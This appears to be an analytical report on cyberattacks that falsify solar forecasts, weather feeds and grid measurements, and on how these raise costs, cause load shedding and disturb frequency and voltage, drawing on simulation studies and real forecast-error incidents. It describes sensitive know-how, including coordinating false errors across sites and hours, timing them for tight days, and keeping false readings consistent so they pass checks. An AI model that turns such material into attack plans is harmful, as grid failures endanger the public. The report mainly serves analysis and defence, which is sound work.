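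A *clean reference set* consists of records that the company has verified independently and stores apart from the archive. Every retrained model must forecast these records accurately before the company uses it. If individual forecast errors have a scatter of 5 MW, the average error over 400 independent midday records is uncertain by 5/√400 = 0.25 MW, so a bias of 1 MW would be easy to detect. The company should also check hot days, cloudy days and each season separately, since an overall average can hide a large error under one condition.

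Sievers and colleagues tested two defences of this kind on solar data. When the server gave less weight to models that did badly on trusted data, the computed changes raised the error by 2% instead of 131%. The same defence was weaker when the false records covered only two hours of the day, and the error in those hours still rose by 10%. This is probably because a fault confined to two hours has little effect on a score averaged over the whole day.

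Retraining on a household's own true data removed the added error in both tests. The retrained model was slightly more accurate than the shared model had been without an attack, so much of the benefit probably came from the household's own records. This defence would not help the household whose records were false, or a forecasting company whose only archive had been altered.

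## How a false forecast changes schedules, costs and supply

False data in a live feed or the training archive leaves the operator with a solar forecast that is too high or too low. The damage depends on which power stations the operator switches on in response and how much spare capacity remains once the true output becomes clear.

### Too much solar in the forecast

In an illustrative grid, demand will be 10,000 MW at noon tomorrow. Its 4,000 MW of solar panels will produce 2,000 MW under broken cloud. Nuclear and other stations with constant output supply 5,000 MW, and gas stations supply the rest. The operator also wants 400 MW of operating reserve on gas stations already running. An attacker falsifies the weather feed, which raises the noon solar forecast from 2,000 to 2,600 MW.

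The table compares an accurate forecast with forecasts that are 600 MW too high or too low. It uses the two stages in *Value-Oriented Forecast Combinations for Unit Commitment* (2025), the day-ahead schedule and the real-time correction.

| Noon, in MW | Accurate forecast | Forecast too high | Forecast too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar forecast | 2,000 | 2,600 | 1,400 |
| Expected output of other stations | 8,000 | 7,400 | 8,600 |
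| Capacity switched on, with reserve | 8,400 | 7,800 | 9,000 |
| Output actually needed from other stations | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Capacity left over | 400 | −200 | 1,000 |

With the high forecast, the error uses up the whole reserve and leaves a gap of 200 MW. The day-ahead calculation does not show this gap because, with 2,600 MW of solar in the input, 7,800 MW of other capacity appears to be enough. In the model in *Scarcity Pricing for State-of-Charge Management in Real-Time Markets Under Intra-Day Uncertainty* (2026), that calculation adds a penalty to any schedule that leaves demand unserved or reserve short, but none applies here. Later calculations in the model cannot change the day-ahead decisions about slow-starting stations.

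The operator can cover the gap if it finds 200 MW at short notice, for example from old gas turbines that start within minutes or from a neighbouring grid. Suppose this power costs $200 per megawatt-hour and power from the ordinary gas stations costs $50. The false forecast then adds 200 × (200 − 50) = $30,000 an hour to the operator's costs, minus what it saved by starting fewer gas stations. The reserve covers the first 400 MW of the error at almost no extra fuel cost, because it comes from the same kind of station that would have run anyway.

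Some operators also count switched-off stations as reserve if they can start fast enough, and *Scarcity Pricing* does the same. If the 400 MW already includes the quick turbines, those turbines cannot also cover the last 200 MW.

If the operator can find only 120 MW, it must cut off some customers to keep supply and demand in balance, which is called load shedding. Here it would shed 80 MW, or 0.8% of demand. If customers value each lost megawatt-hour at $10,000, the false forecast costs about $814,000 an hour, 27 times as much as when the operator could cover the whole gap. The cost rises slowly with the size of the error until the operator runs out of spare power, and then rises much faster.

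The error is dangerous even when nobody loses power at first. The 400 MW of reserve would normally cover the sudden failure of a 300 MW station, but because the false forecast means it is already in use, such a failure could force the operator to cut off 300 MW of demand. An operator may therefore start load shedding earlier to keep some reserve available. If supply falls short of demand even briefly, the grid's frequency falls.

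### Too little solar in the forecast

If the attacker lowers the forecast to 1,400 MW, the operator switches on 4,000 MW of gas stations instead of 3,400 MW, and at noon they have to produce only 3,000 MW. Nobody loses power, but the operator has paid to start 600 MW of stations it did not need, and stations at part load burn more fuel per megawatt-hour. If the extra starts cost $30,000 and the wasted fuel costs $5,000 an hour, the attack costs the operator $70,000 over eight hours.

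Excess capacity can also force *curtailment*, in which the operator tells solar plants to produce less than they could because the other stations cannot reduce their output enough. Suppose the gas stations cannot run below half their capacity, and demand on a mild Sunday is only 7,500 MW. With the low forecast, the operator switches on 6,500 MW, made up of the 5,000 MW of constant output and 1,500 MW of gas. Together these stations can go no lower than 5,750 MW, but with 2,000 MW of solar the grid needs only 5,500 MW from them, so the operator has to curtail 250 MW of solar. With an accurate forecast, the operator would have switched on only 900 MW of gas and would not have had to curtail any solar.

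A study published by the Australian Renewable Energy Agency (ARENA) examined forecast errors for wind rather than solar. It compared the effects of current errors with those of errors twice as large, half as large and zero. Larger errors led operators to schedule more thermal stations and storage, which increased curtailment. Larger errors also increased the hours of unserved demand and the time prices were at the market's upper limit.

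The RMSE ignores the direction of an error, so it can be a poor guide to cost. *An AI-Based Decision-Support Pipeline for Day-Ahead Photovoltaic Forecasting* (2026) shows this with a simplified cost formula that treats every hour separately. When a megawatt-hour of shortfall cost three times as much as one of surplus, a boosted-tree model led to lower costs than a combination of models, even though the combination had a lower RMSE. A study that reports only how far an attack raised the RMSE therefore does not show what the attack would cost a grid.

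### False temperatures and the demand forecast

Researchers first traced the effect of falsified forecast inputs on power station schedules by attacking demand forecasts. A demand forecast that is 600 MW too low leaves the same shortfall in scheduled generation as a solar forecast that is 600 MW too high.

In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) trained three neural networks on Swiss demand and weather forecasts for the main Swiss cities. The simulated attacker could change only the temperatures, which operators often get from outside services, and did not know the networks' parameters. The attacker used either a substitute model or the forecasts that the real model returned for different inputs.

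The forecast's average error was between 1.5% and 1.7% of demand with true temperatures, and between 9% and 13% with temperatures falsified by up to 4°F (2.2°C). Changing the temperature by only 1°F moved the forecast by more than 500 MW in some hours, on a system where demand ranged from 6,500 to 9,500 MW.

Chen, Tan and Zhang then used the false forecasts to schedule seven simulated power stations with a total capacity of 11,900 MW. When the attacker raised the demand forecast, the operator started stations it did not need. Normal operation cost about $72,000 an hour, and on some days the unneeded stations added four to five times that amount, or roughly a fifth of a normal day's cost.

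Lowering the forecast had worse effects. Over ten weeks, the simulated operator had to shed load on 27% of days when the attacker used a substitute model and on 31% when it queried the real one. On 86% to 90% of days, the stations could not raise or lower their output fast enough to follow true demand. Chen, Tan and Zhang give no comparable figure for days with true temperatures, so the attack may not have caused all of those ramping problems.

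The simulated grid had few ways to recover from a false forecast. Its reserve was 3% of forecast demand, at most about 285 MW, while the attack lowered the forecast by more than 1,000 MW in some hours. In one published example, the false forecast led the operator to leave a 1,500 MW station switched off. Total capacity exceeded the highest demand by 2,400 MW, but the operator shed load because the model did not let it import power or start another station after the day-ahead decision. The real Swiss grid, by contrast, has strong links to its neighbours and a great deal of hydropower that can start quickly.

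The same group added power lines to its model in Chen, Tan and colleagues (2019), *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks*. One of their standard test grids had 14 *buses*, the points where lines, stations and customers connect. They tested it on 122 days when true forecasts never led to load shedding. An attacker who knew the grid's layout and could change the temperature data by 5°F caused load shedding on more than 100 of those days. On more than 40 days, falsifying the forecast for a single bus was enough.

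One bus on such a small grid can carry a large share of total demand, so the single-bus effect would probably be smaller on a national grid. In the group's one-day example on a 118-bus grid, a few false local forecasts led to overloaded lines and load shedding. Both grids had total capacity of more than one and a half times peak demand, but the reserve was again 3%, and the operator again could not revise the day-ahead schedule.

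After a blackout, the operator of a damaged distribution network reconnects customers in stages, using a demand forecast to decide how many the available supply can support. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) describes how a false forecast can produce a plan that reconnects more demand than the network can supply, causing the restoration to fail.

### Falsified weather feeds for solar and wind power

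Two 2023 studies by the same group applied the attack to renewable energy forecasts instead of demand forecasts. In one of them, *Assessment of spatiotemporally coordinated cyberattacks on renewable energy forecasting in smart energy system* (Ruan, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a simulated attacker falsifies the weather data that forecasting models download from outside services. The attacker also chooses which solar and wind sites' forecasts to distort, and in which hours, so that the errors add up when they do the most harm.

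The attacker's best choice is hard to find because the forecasting model is a neural network, which ordinary optimisation software cannot handle as part of a larger problem. Ruan and colleagues instead used a step-by-step gradient method, testing a white-box version and a black-box version that used substitute models.

They ran the attack on a 39-bus test grid with several shares of renewable power and several attack strengths. They concluded that it could cause "enormous economic losses" and even make the system collapse. The companion study, *On Vulnerability of Renewable Energy Forecasting* (2023), tested an attack on the same kind of weather feed with a 30-bus grid and reached a similar conclusion, including possible collapse.

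In the illustrative grid, the error caused by a false forecast grows with solar's share of demand. If the attacker always makes the forecast 30% too high, the error at noon is 150 MW when solar supplies 5% of demand, 600 MW at 20% and 1,200 MW at 40%. If the reserve stays at 400 MW, the error exceeds it once solar supplies more than about 13% of demand. In practice, an operator with more solar power would hold more reserve because its ordinary forecast errors would also be larger.

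The two studies are the most direct evidence that false weather data could affect the electricity supply by distorting a renewable forecast, but both are simulations on small benchmark grids. Whether a similar attack would make a real grid collapse depends heavily on the grid's reserves, its links to other grids and what the operator does in the hours after the schedule is set.

### False measurements and overloaded lines

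A related attack keeps the total solar output correct but misstates where it is produced. Suppose a line with a limit of 500 MW carries 450 MW from a sunny region to a city. The attacker raises the reported solar output in the region by 100 MW and lowers it in the city by 100 MW, so the calculated flow on the line rises to 550 MW. To relieve this false overload, the operator turns down cheap stations in the region and runs more expensive ones in the city, or cuts off customers there if the city has no spare stations.

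Verma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Solar Integration on Grid Security*, simulated a false data attack on a 118-bus grid with demand of 4,242 MW. They falsified real-time measurements, not forecasts, so the attack affected the economic dispatch of running stations but not the decision about which stations to start. The false changes in demand added up to zero across the grid, as did those in solar output, which kept the readings consistent with one another and let them pass the control room's checks.

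Earlier attacks of this type did not falsify power station readings because control room operators can check a large station's output with the station itself. Many small solar plants have no direct link to the control room, so Verma and colleagues assumed that an attacker could also falsify those plants' readings. The table shows the harm in one hour, compared with a normal operating cost of about $135,000.

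| Falsified data | Added cost per hour | Load shed |
|---|---|---|
| Solar only, by up to 50% | $3,250 | 34 MW |
| Demand only, at night | $8,700 | 76 MW |
| Both, solar by up to 25% | $15,300 | 101 MW |
| Both, solar by up to 50% | $24,100 | 126 MW |
| Both, solar by up to 75% | $40,200 | 235 MW |

Falsifying both solar and demand data raised costs by about twice the sum of the increases from falsifying each alone. False solar data alone raised costs by only 2.4%. The headline result of $24,100 and 126 MW therefore depends mainly on the attacker also being able to falsify demand readings by as much as half across the whole grid.

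The attacker also needs to know the true demand at every bus, the true flow on every line, how each station and customer affects each line, the capacity of the solar plants, and the current irradiance. Verma and colleagues call this partial information, but few people outside the control room would have it. The attackers in the demand-forecast studies needed far less information.

The dollar figures probably understate the harm per customer and overstate how readily an operator would cut people off. In the solar-only case, the added cost is about $96 for each megawatt-hour of lost supply, so the simulation must have put a low price on load shedding. At the $10,000 per megawatt-hour assumed for the illustrative grid, losing 34 MW for an hour would cost $340,000, and an operator would use almost any other option first.

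### Factories that follow price forecasts

False solar forecasts can also mislead electricity consumers. In *demand response*, consumers shift their use to hours when power is cheap. A factory that can store its product can do this, but it has to plan ahead using a price forecast, which depends on the solar forecast.

Kortmann and Cramer measured how much a factory would lose if an attacker falsified the solar, wind and demand forecasts and the previous day's prices that feed a price forecast. They compared two white-box attacks on the German market. One made the price forecast as wrong as possible. The other, a *mirror* attack, tried to invert the daily price pattern so that expensive hours looked cheap.

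The first attack produced price errors two to three times as large, but the mirror attack did more harm. The schedule depends on which hours look cheapest, so a large error that shifts all prices equally doesn't change it. Suppose power costs €40 at night and €100 in the evening. If the false forecast adds €50 to both prices, the factory still runs at night and loses nothing. If it swaps the two prices, the factory runs in the evening and pays €100 instead of €40.

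The table shows the mirror attack's effect on four simulated factories in November 2024. The limits are in standard deviations of the input data. Kortmann and Cramer judged that people would easily notice changes above 0.1.

| Product | Saving from demand response | Lost at a limit of 0.1 | Lost at a limit of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | €81,000 | €2,900 | €60,400 |
| Chlorine and alkali | €9,000 | €600 | €8,000 |
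| Aluminium | €305,000 | €16,800 | €401,500 |
| Hydrogen | €896,000 | €40,900 | €785,500 |

All four factories kept more than 90% of their savings at the lower limit. At the higher limit, the aluminium factory would have been better off running at a constant rate. In a separate test covering all of 2024, the attack did less harm in summer, when solar power makes midday electricity so cheap that false inputs can't easily reverse the price pattern.

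A factory that mistakenly runs in the evening also adds demand when the grid may be short of power. If many factories used the same false forecast, their combined demand could cause problems for the grid operator too. Kortmann and Cramer calculated only the factories' electricity bills, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### What ordinary forecast errors cost

Operators deal with wrong solar forecasts every day, usually at small cost. Berkeley Lab's *What is the Cost of Errors in Solar Power Forecasts?* (2022) gives the example of an unexpectedly cloudy day. Fast gas turbines replace the missing solar power, although a more efficient gas plant could have done so with enough warning. The cost of the error is the difference between what the turbines cost to run and what the more efficient plant would have cost.

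The full study, Wang, Millstein and colleagues (2022), *The cost of day-ahead solar forecasting errors in the United States*, estimated this cost from market prices at 667 solar plants in five American markets between 2012 and 2019. For each hour, they calculated

cost = (real-time price − day-ahead price) × (forecast output − actual output)

If a plant sells 100 MWh a day ahead at $40 per MWh and then produces only 90 MWh, it must buy the missing 10 MWh at the real-time price. If that price is $60, the error costs 10 × (60 − 40) = $200, or about $2.20 per MWh produced. If the real-time price is below $40, the plant gains from the error, and over a year such gains offset part of the losses.

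Wang and colleagues used a public weather model for the forecasts and found that forecast errors cost an average of no more than $1 per megawatt-hour of solar output in every year except 2016, when the average was $1.50. Wholesale electricity cost roughly $20 to $40 per megawatt-hour in those years. From 2017 to 2019, the average error cost was close to $1 in California and New England and close to zero in the three markets with less solar power. California had a much larger share of solar than New England but similar error costs, so the cost does not simply rise with the share.

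These figures leave out the cost of errors in forecasts made during the day and extra fees for missed forecasts. They also use hourly average prices, which hide brief spikes. California accounts for 77% of the capacity studied, so the national average mostly reflects conditions there. The data also end in 2019, before batteries became common on the American grid.

A newer simulation suggests that the cost of forecast errors can stay low on a grid with far more solar power if it also has plenty of storage. *Getting Brighter* (2026) modelled the southeastern United States with solar supplying about 35% of electricity and battery capacity equal to a third of peak demand. Better day-ahead forecasts saved $87 million a year, or $0.13 per megawatt-hour of demand and about $0.37 per megawatt-hour of solar output. They also reduced the reserve needed for forecast errors by 30%.

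### Why deliberate errors can cost more

The average cost of ordinary forecast errors is a poor guide to the cost of an attack because large errors cost disproportionately more than small ones. *Have wind and solar energy increased electricity price volatility?* (2026) uses a simple model in which the price rises linearly with the output needed from thermal stations. The gap between the real-time and day-ahead prices is then b × ε, where ε is the forecast error for the whole grid and b is the rise in price for each extra megawatt. Multiplying this gap by the error gives a cost of b × ε², so an error ten times as large costs a hundred times as much.

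Suppose the illustrative grid has 100 solar plants, each with a typical forecast error of 6 MW. If the errors are independent, the total forecast is typically off by √100 × 6 = 60 MW, but if one false weather feed raises every forecast by 6 MW, the total is off by 600 MW. With b at $0.01, the independent errors cost about $36 an hour and the shared error costs $3,600. The $3,600 figure is too low when spare capacity is scarce, because prices then rise much faster than linearly. In the earlier calculation, the same 600 MW error cost $30,000 an hour without load shedding and $814,000 an hour with it.

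Ordinary errors are also partly correlated, since one weather system can cover a whole region. In September 2020, wildfire smoke reduced California's solar output by about 10% to 30% in peak hours, according to *Smoke from 2020 United States wildfires* (Juliano, Jiménez and colleagues, 2022). The day-ahead forecasts were substantially wrong because the weather models did not properly account for smoke. When Juliano and colleagues included it, the bias in the irradiance forecast fell by nearly half. The shortfall in the illustrative grid is 23% of the false forecast, so an attack of that size would resemble a day of unpredicted smoke.

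An attacker can also choose the direction and timing of the forecast error. Random errors make the forecast too high at some times and too low at others, and most of them fall in hours when the operator has power to spare. An attacker who wants to cause a shortage would always raise the forecast, and would wait for a hot afternoon or a day when a large power station is out of service.

A solar forecast can be badly wrong only when there is a lot of sun, which limits the attacker's choice of hour. Grids with much solar power are often hardest to run in the early evening, when demand is high and solar output is fading. If the illustrative grid expects 200 MW of solar at 7 p.m., a forecast that is 30% too high is wrong by 60 MW, well within the reserve.

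A yearly average can also hide a serious event. Four hours of load shedding on the illustrative grid would cost about $3.3 million. If the grid's panels produce 7 million MWh a year, that cost adds less than 50 cents per megawatt-hour to the average cost of forecast errors. A study like Wang and colleagues' could include such a day and still report an average near $1.

### How updates during the day shrink the error

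The load-shedding results in the demand-forecast studies depend on the operator never revising the day-ahead schedule. Real operators keep receiving new forecasts. *Nearest Neighbor Functional Curve Completion for Intraday Probabilistic Revisions* (2026) describes how operators use revised forecasts for individual plants to adjust dispatch and reserves. It also proposes giving them a range of likely outcomes to use when they later decide which stations to start.

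On the illustrative grid, suppose the false day-ahead forecast put solar output at 1,000 MW for 9 a.m., but the panels are producing only 770 MW. A new forecast based on live output and satellite images lowers the noon figure from 2,600 to 2,150 MW. The operator now expects to need 7,850 MW from other stations, plus 400 MW of reserve, but has only 7,800 MW switched on. If it can start another 450 MW of gas stations within three hours, it will have 8,250 MW available at noon. Actual solar output is still 150 MW below the new forecast, but 250 MW of reserve remains and nobody loses power.

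The correction works only if some unused stations can start in time, and may cost more than an accurate schedule would have. *Considering the multi-time scale rolling optimization scheduling method of micro-energy network* (2025) found that rescheduling during the day eliminated the shortfall in the day-ahead plan for a simulated local energy network. The charge for missing solar power fell from 311 yuan to zero, but the revised schedule still curtailed some solar and wind power.

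An attacker could also falsify the live solar readings to try to prevent the correction. This would require access to many plants or to the systems that collect their data, and it would not hide the shortage. At 9 a.m. the other stations would still have to produce 230 MW more than planned. Operators might attribute the shortage to higher demand instead of missing solar power, but they would need the same extra stations in either case.

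## When a false forecast can disturb frequency and voltage

A grid's frequency changes when power stations deliver more or less power than customers use. A false solar forecast causes such an imbalance only if it leads the operator to schedule the wrong amount of other generation and the reserves cannot make up the difference. It can disturb voltage more directly, because some control systems adjust solar inverters based on reported or predicted output.

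### From an imbalance to a change in frequency

The generators in large power stations all turn in step, and their speed sets the grid's frequency, normally 50 or 60 Hz. If demand exceeds generation, the machines lose some of their energy of rotation and slow down. Their controllers respond within seconds by raising output, and many motors on the grid use a little less power as they slow. Together these responses stop the fall, and the frequency settles at a new value that differs from the old one by

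Δf = −ΔP/β

where ΔP is the missing power in MW and β is the system's response in MW per Hz. Slower reserves then bring the frequency back to normal over the following minutes.

Suppose an isolated grid with 10,000 MW of demand has a β of 1,000 MW per Hz. A shortfall of 200 MW lowers its frequency by 0.2 Hz, from 50 to 49.8 Hz. In continental Europe, the 3,000 MW of fastest reserve is fully used when the frequency is 0.2 Hz away from 50 Hz, which implies a β of at least 15,000 MW per Hz. A 200 MW shortfall there would lower the frequency by at most about 0.013 Hz.

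These figures assume that the running stations can still raise their output. If a false forecast has already used up the reserve, as in the noon scheduling example, only demand responds to the falling frequency. If demand falls by 2% for each hertz, β on the isolated grid drops from 1,000 to 200, and the same 200 MW shortfall lowers the frequency to 49 Hz. At that level, relays in continental Europe start cutting off customers automatically.

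### Slow errors and sudden failures

An error in a day-ahead solar forecast usually grows as the sun climbs. In the scheduling example, it rose from 230 MW at 9 a.m. to 600 MW at noon, or about 2 MW a minute. If dispatch is recalculated every five minutes, operators have to dispatch about 10 MW more each time.

When a power station fails, all its output disappears at once. The frequency then starts to fall at a rate of

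ΔP × f₀ / (2E)

where f₀ is the normal frequency and E is the energy stored in the rotating machines. If the isolated grid has 40,000 megawatt-seconds of stored energy and loses a 300 MW station, the rate is 300 × 50 / 80,000, or about 0.19 Hz per second. Only automatic controllers are fast enough to stop that.

The error from a false forecast tends to build slowly, which gives the operator time to start other stations, buy power from neighbours or, as a last resort, cut off selected customers in a controlled way. The frequency is at greater risk if a sudden failure happens at the same time.

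On 9 January 2019, a technical fault caused a similar problem in Europe, although the false data was a live measurement rather than a forecast. According to *Continental Europe Significant Frequency Deviations* (2019) by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, a measurement on four lines between Germany and Austria froze at 13:25. The stuck value went into the automatic controller that balances the German grid, and the frequency across continental Europe was on average 0.03 Hz too low. At 15,000 MW per Hz, that corresponds to about 450 MW of missing power.

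Such a deviation is usually too small to threaten security on its own (ENTSO-E, *Long Lasting Frequency Deviations*). But at 21:02 on 10 January, more than 31 hours after the measurement froze, it coincided with a large dip of the kind that regularly occurs when power stations switch from one hour's schedule to the next. The frequency dropped to 49.8 Hz for nine seconds, the largest deviation since 2006, when the frequency fell to 49.0 Hz (ENTSO-E, *Technical report on the January 2019 significant frequency deviations in Continental Europe*, 2019).

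### Large forecast errors on real grids

The best-documented case of a large solar forecast error not caused by an attack occurred in Switzerland. On Monday 22 April 2024, solar plants produced much less than expected, and the Swiss grid was short by up to 1,400 MW. The electricity regulator ElCom, in *Regelzonen-Ausgeglichenheit* (2024), attributed the shortfall mainly to errors in the solar forecasts over the weekend. Existing reserves and procedures brought the situation under control, and ElCom concluded that stable operation was never at risk. The reserve energy for that day cost about 7.1 million francs.

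In Chen, Tan and Zhang's simulation of the Swiss grid, which allowed no imports, errors of similar size led to load shedding. If nothing had replaced the 1,400 MW, the frequency in continental Europe would have fallen by about 0.09 Hz. On an isolated grid with a β of 1,000 MW/Hz, it would have fallen by 1.4 Hz, enough to trigger automatic load shedding.

Other days in 2024 came closer to the limit. Rüede (2025) reports in *Stable grid operation with high solar power production*, an article for the Swiss transmission operator Swissgrid, that on several occasions reserves could not balance the fluctuations. Cooperation with neighbouring operators resolved the imbalances. ElCom counted 20 deviations above 1,000 MW by 20 June 2024, compared with four in all of 2023. According to Swissgrid's *Annual Report 2024*, solar forecast errors had become large enough to affect the system frequency.

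The errors were hard to catch early because many forecasts were out of date. Switzerland has about 650 electricity companies, and many leave their offices empty at weekends, so nobody updates their forecasts (Bluewin, *Electricity companies don't look at the weather at the weekend*). A forecast left over from Friday has much the same effect as an attacker replaying old weather data. Swissgrid also receives only limited meter data from the lower levels of the grid, as Rüede notes.

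Switzerland's grid is linked to its neighbours' grids, but it does not have full access to their reserves. The country has no electricity agreement with the EU, so it cannot use PICASSO, the European platform for trading one type of reserve energy. Swissgrid (2025) warned that this limits the supply of reserve energy when Switzerland needs a lot of it. The possible forecast errors are also growing, since by the end of 2025 solar output covered all Swiss consumption in some hours (Swissgrid, *PV Forecasting*).

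In June 2019 Germany had an even more serious shortage, but solar forecasts played a smaller part in it. Power companies there have to match supply and demand within their own portfolios of customers and plants every quarter of an hour. On 6, 12 and 25 June, many portfolios were short at the same time, and the four transmission operators needed more reserve than they held. The operators said in a written statement, quoted by Clean Energy Wire, that the situation "could only be managed with the support of European partners". The frequency fell throughout the European grid.

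The operators' first analysis, *Systembilanzabweichung 06.06.19, 12.06.19, 25/26.06.19* (2019), attributes the imbalances on the first two days partly to a fast-moving storm front. The forecast errors were mainly in wind and only partly in solar. On 12 June, maintenance also closed the main short-term power exchange from 9 to 10 a.m., while solar output was rising, which made it harder for traders to correct their positions. But 25 June had no notable forecast error. The analysis suggests that prices were the cause that day, because a company could pay less for running short than for buying the missing power on the market.

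The German government went further, telling parliament that forecast errors for renewable plants could not explain the imbalances (Bundesregierung, *Gefährdung der Versorgungssicherheit durch Engpässe in der Stromerzeugung*, 2019). The energy regulator, Bundesnetzagentur (2020), later found that five companies had not balanced their portfolios properly. It also ruled that companies may not include energy they do not have in their generation forecasts. Doing so comes close to false forecasting, but the regulator treated it as a breach of contract, not as tampering by an outsider, and the companies could appeal. It separately examined whether traders had exploited the shortage (Bundesnetzagentur, *Market manipulation in the wholesale energy market in connection with imbalances*, 2020).

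June 2019 is therefore weak evidence about the danger of solar forecast errors, but it does show what a large grid can do once its ordinary reserves run out. The operators offset some of the shortage against surpluses in neighbouring countries, bought power on the exchange, used emergency reserves from abroad and reduced supply to large customers who had agreed to this in advance. On 25 June, 7 GW of generation and flexible demand was still available on the market, but nobody had bought it in time.

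A small isolated grid has far fewer options. At 2:18 p.m. on 13 October 2019, the whole power system in Alice Springs, in the Australian outback, shut down. About 12,000 customers lost power for 30 minutes to 10 hours (NT Utilities Commission, *August 2024 Progress Report*, 2024). A passing cloud had suddenly cut the output of the 4 MW Uterne solar farm and of rooftop panels (Australian Energy Council, *Is there a cloud over NT's energy transition?*, 2020).

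A few megawatts matter on a grid of that size. If β is 20 MW per Hz, losing 4 MW lowers the frequency by 0.2 Hz, as much as losing 3,000 MW does in continental Europe. The error can also develop within minutes, because a single cloud can cover most of a town's panels in that time.

The cloud triggered the blackout, but the Northern Territory's Utilities Commission, quoted by the campaign group Environment Centre NT, did not consider the unforeseen drop in solar output a root cause and found multiple failures in the system. The independent engineers who investigated called cloud cover a normal event that a well-designed power system can handle. A false forecast on such a grid could likewise trigger a blackout, but probably only if other protections were already weak.

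### How false solar data affects voltage

Frequency is practically the same across a whole grid, but voltage differs from place to place. Solar panels raise the voltage where they feed in, especially at the end of a long line. The rise is approximately

ΔV = (R × P + X × Q) / V

where P is the power that the plant sends into the line, V is the line's voltage, and R and X are its resistance and reactance. Q is reactive power, which flows back and forth without delivering any energy on average but does change the voltage. An inverter can absorb reactive power, which makes Q negative and lowers the voltage.

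Suppose a plant sends 3 MW into a 10,000-volt line whose resistance and reactance are both 2 ohms. The voltage at the plant rises by 2 × 3,000,000 / 10,000 = 600 volts, or 6%. If the network company wants to keep voltages within 5% of normal, it can set the inverter to absorb 1.45 megavars (the unit for reactive power), which lowers the voltage by 290 volts and leaves a rise of 3.1%. But if false data puts the plant's output at 1.5 MW, the controller calculates a rise of only 3% and doesn't adjust the inverter, so the true voltage stays 6% above normal.

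An inverter that reacts only to the voltage at its own terminals is immune to false forecasts and false readings from elsewhere. A central controller is vulnerable because it collects data from the whole local network and sends each inverter its setting. Some controllers also use predictions, for example to adjust a transformer before the voltage changes.

In *False Data Injection Impact on High RES Power Systems*, Bragatto, Bucarelli and colleagues (2023) simulated a central controller on a network with 118 nodes, each a small substation with customers and solar panels. Every minute, the controller calculated the voltages from reported consumption and solar output. If the voltage at any node was more than 5% from normal, the controller searched for better inverter and transformer settings. The simulation covered the day with the largest flow of surplus solar power out of the network.

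Without the controller, the voltage at one or more nodes was more than 5% above normal for 67.8% of the day. With the controller and true data, this fell to 7.4%, and no node's voltage was ever more than 10% above normal. Bragatto and colleagues then falsified consumption and output data at a quarter, half or three quarters of the nodes. *Spot* errors were random jumps in individual readings, and *drift* errors shifted a node's readings from some point onwards. The voltages in the table are multiples of the normal value.

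| Falsified nodes | Highest voltage | Time above 1.05 | Time above 1.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.056 | 7.4% | 0% |
| 25%, half spot and half drift | 1.127 | 31.5% | 6.0% |
| 50%, spot | 1.164 | 48.4% | 15.0% |
| 50%, drift | 1.181 | 64.4% | 29.6% |
| 75%, spot | 1.252 | 63.7% | 31.4% |
| 75%, drift | 1.215 | 65.1% | 31.0% |

The row for 25% is an average of ten runs with false data at different nodes. In at least one run, no voltage went above the 10% limit, so the result depends heavily on where the false data is. With false data at three quarters of the nodes, the controller barely reduced the time above 1.05.

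Bragatto and colleagues concluded that drift can do more harm than spot errors. The table supports this for half the nodes, but for three quarters of the nodes the two did about equal harm, and spot errors led to the highest voltage overall.

The study also found that small falsifications spread over many nodes were more dangerous than large ones at a few. A likely reason is that the voltage at the end of a line depends on the flows along its whole length, so small errors at many nodes add up. Small errors are also harder to notice. The published figures do not include a direct comparison of the two patterns, so the size of the difference is unclear.

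The simulated conditions were severe. Each node's solar capacity was three to four times its peak demand, and nearly three quarters of the solar energy flowed out of the network. Bragatto and colleagues assumed that nobody detected the false data. They also did not simulate protective equipment disconnecting plants or substations, which excessive voltage can cause on a real network. Such disconnections would normally be a local problem and could affect the frequency only if plants disconnected in many places at once.

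### False signals to and from small generators

An operator who can see a shortage developing has time to act. Kim, Bhela and colleagues (2022), in *Identification of Intraday False Data Injection Attack on DER Dispatch Signals*, simulated an attack that hides the shortage. It falsified the instructions to small generators, so they produced less than the operator had ordered. It also falsified their output readings, so the operator saw the amount ordered. This gives the attacker partial control of the plants, as taking over inverters does, and goes well beyond falsifying a forecast.

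The test grid had 187 buses and used data from Holy Cross Energy, an electricity company in Colorado. Kim and colleagues multiplied its solar output by six, which brought solar to about 15% of generation, and set the reserve at 5% of demand. They tracked the *margin*, the reserve left after the generators' hidden deviations.

On a cloudy day, the margin ran out by 14:30 while the control room's screen still showed a steady margin. In a second test, on a sunny day, the attacker falsified instructions to reduce customers' demand. The margin started to shrink at 13:00 and ran out at 15:20, and the screen again showed nothing unusual.

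Kim and colleagues also built a machine-learning detector that predicts the margin two hours ahead from the previous six hours of instructions, readings and voltages. On the cloudy day, it would have warned the operator by 13:00, an hour and a half before the margin ran out. On the sunny day, it predicted at 13:30 that the margin would fall below 1 MW at 15:30. The margin fell below that level slightly earlier, but the operator would still have had almost two hours' warning.

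Kim and colleagues trained the detector on simulated attacks of the same kind as those in the test, and they do not report how often it would raise a false alarm. It also needs true voltage readings from many places, which few small grids have. The attacker knew the layout and limits of the whole network. The simulation did not calculate the frequency, but a real operator would also see a growing shortage as either a falling frequency or unplanned imports from the neighbouring grid.

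Automated stability checks may also be vulnerable. *False Data Injection Attacks on Data-Driven Algorithms in Smart Grids* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations in which falsified measurements at small generators caused a model to mispredict whether a grid would remain stable after a fault.

### The conditions that have to coincide

A false forecast can generally destabilise the frequency only if four conditions hold at once: a high share of solar power, thin reserves, weak links to other grids and late discovery of the error. The table starts from the noon example on an isolated grid, where the forecast is 30% too high, and changes one condition at a time.

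| Condition changed | Result at noon |
|---|---|
| None | 200 MW short, frequency falls by 1 Hz |
| Solar supplies 5% of demand instead of 20% | The error is 150 MW, and the reserve covers it |
| Reserve of 700 MW instead of 400 MW | The reserve covers the whole error |
| Strong links to a grid the size of continental Europe | Frequency falls by about 0.01 Hz |
| Operator discovers the error at 9 a.m. | Extra stations start in time |

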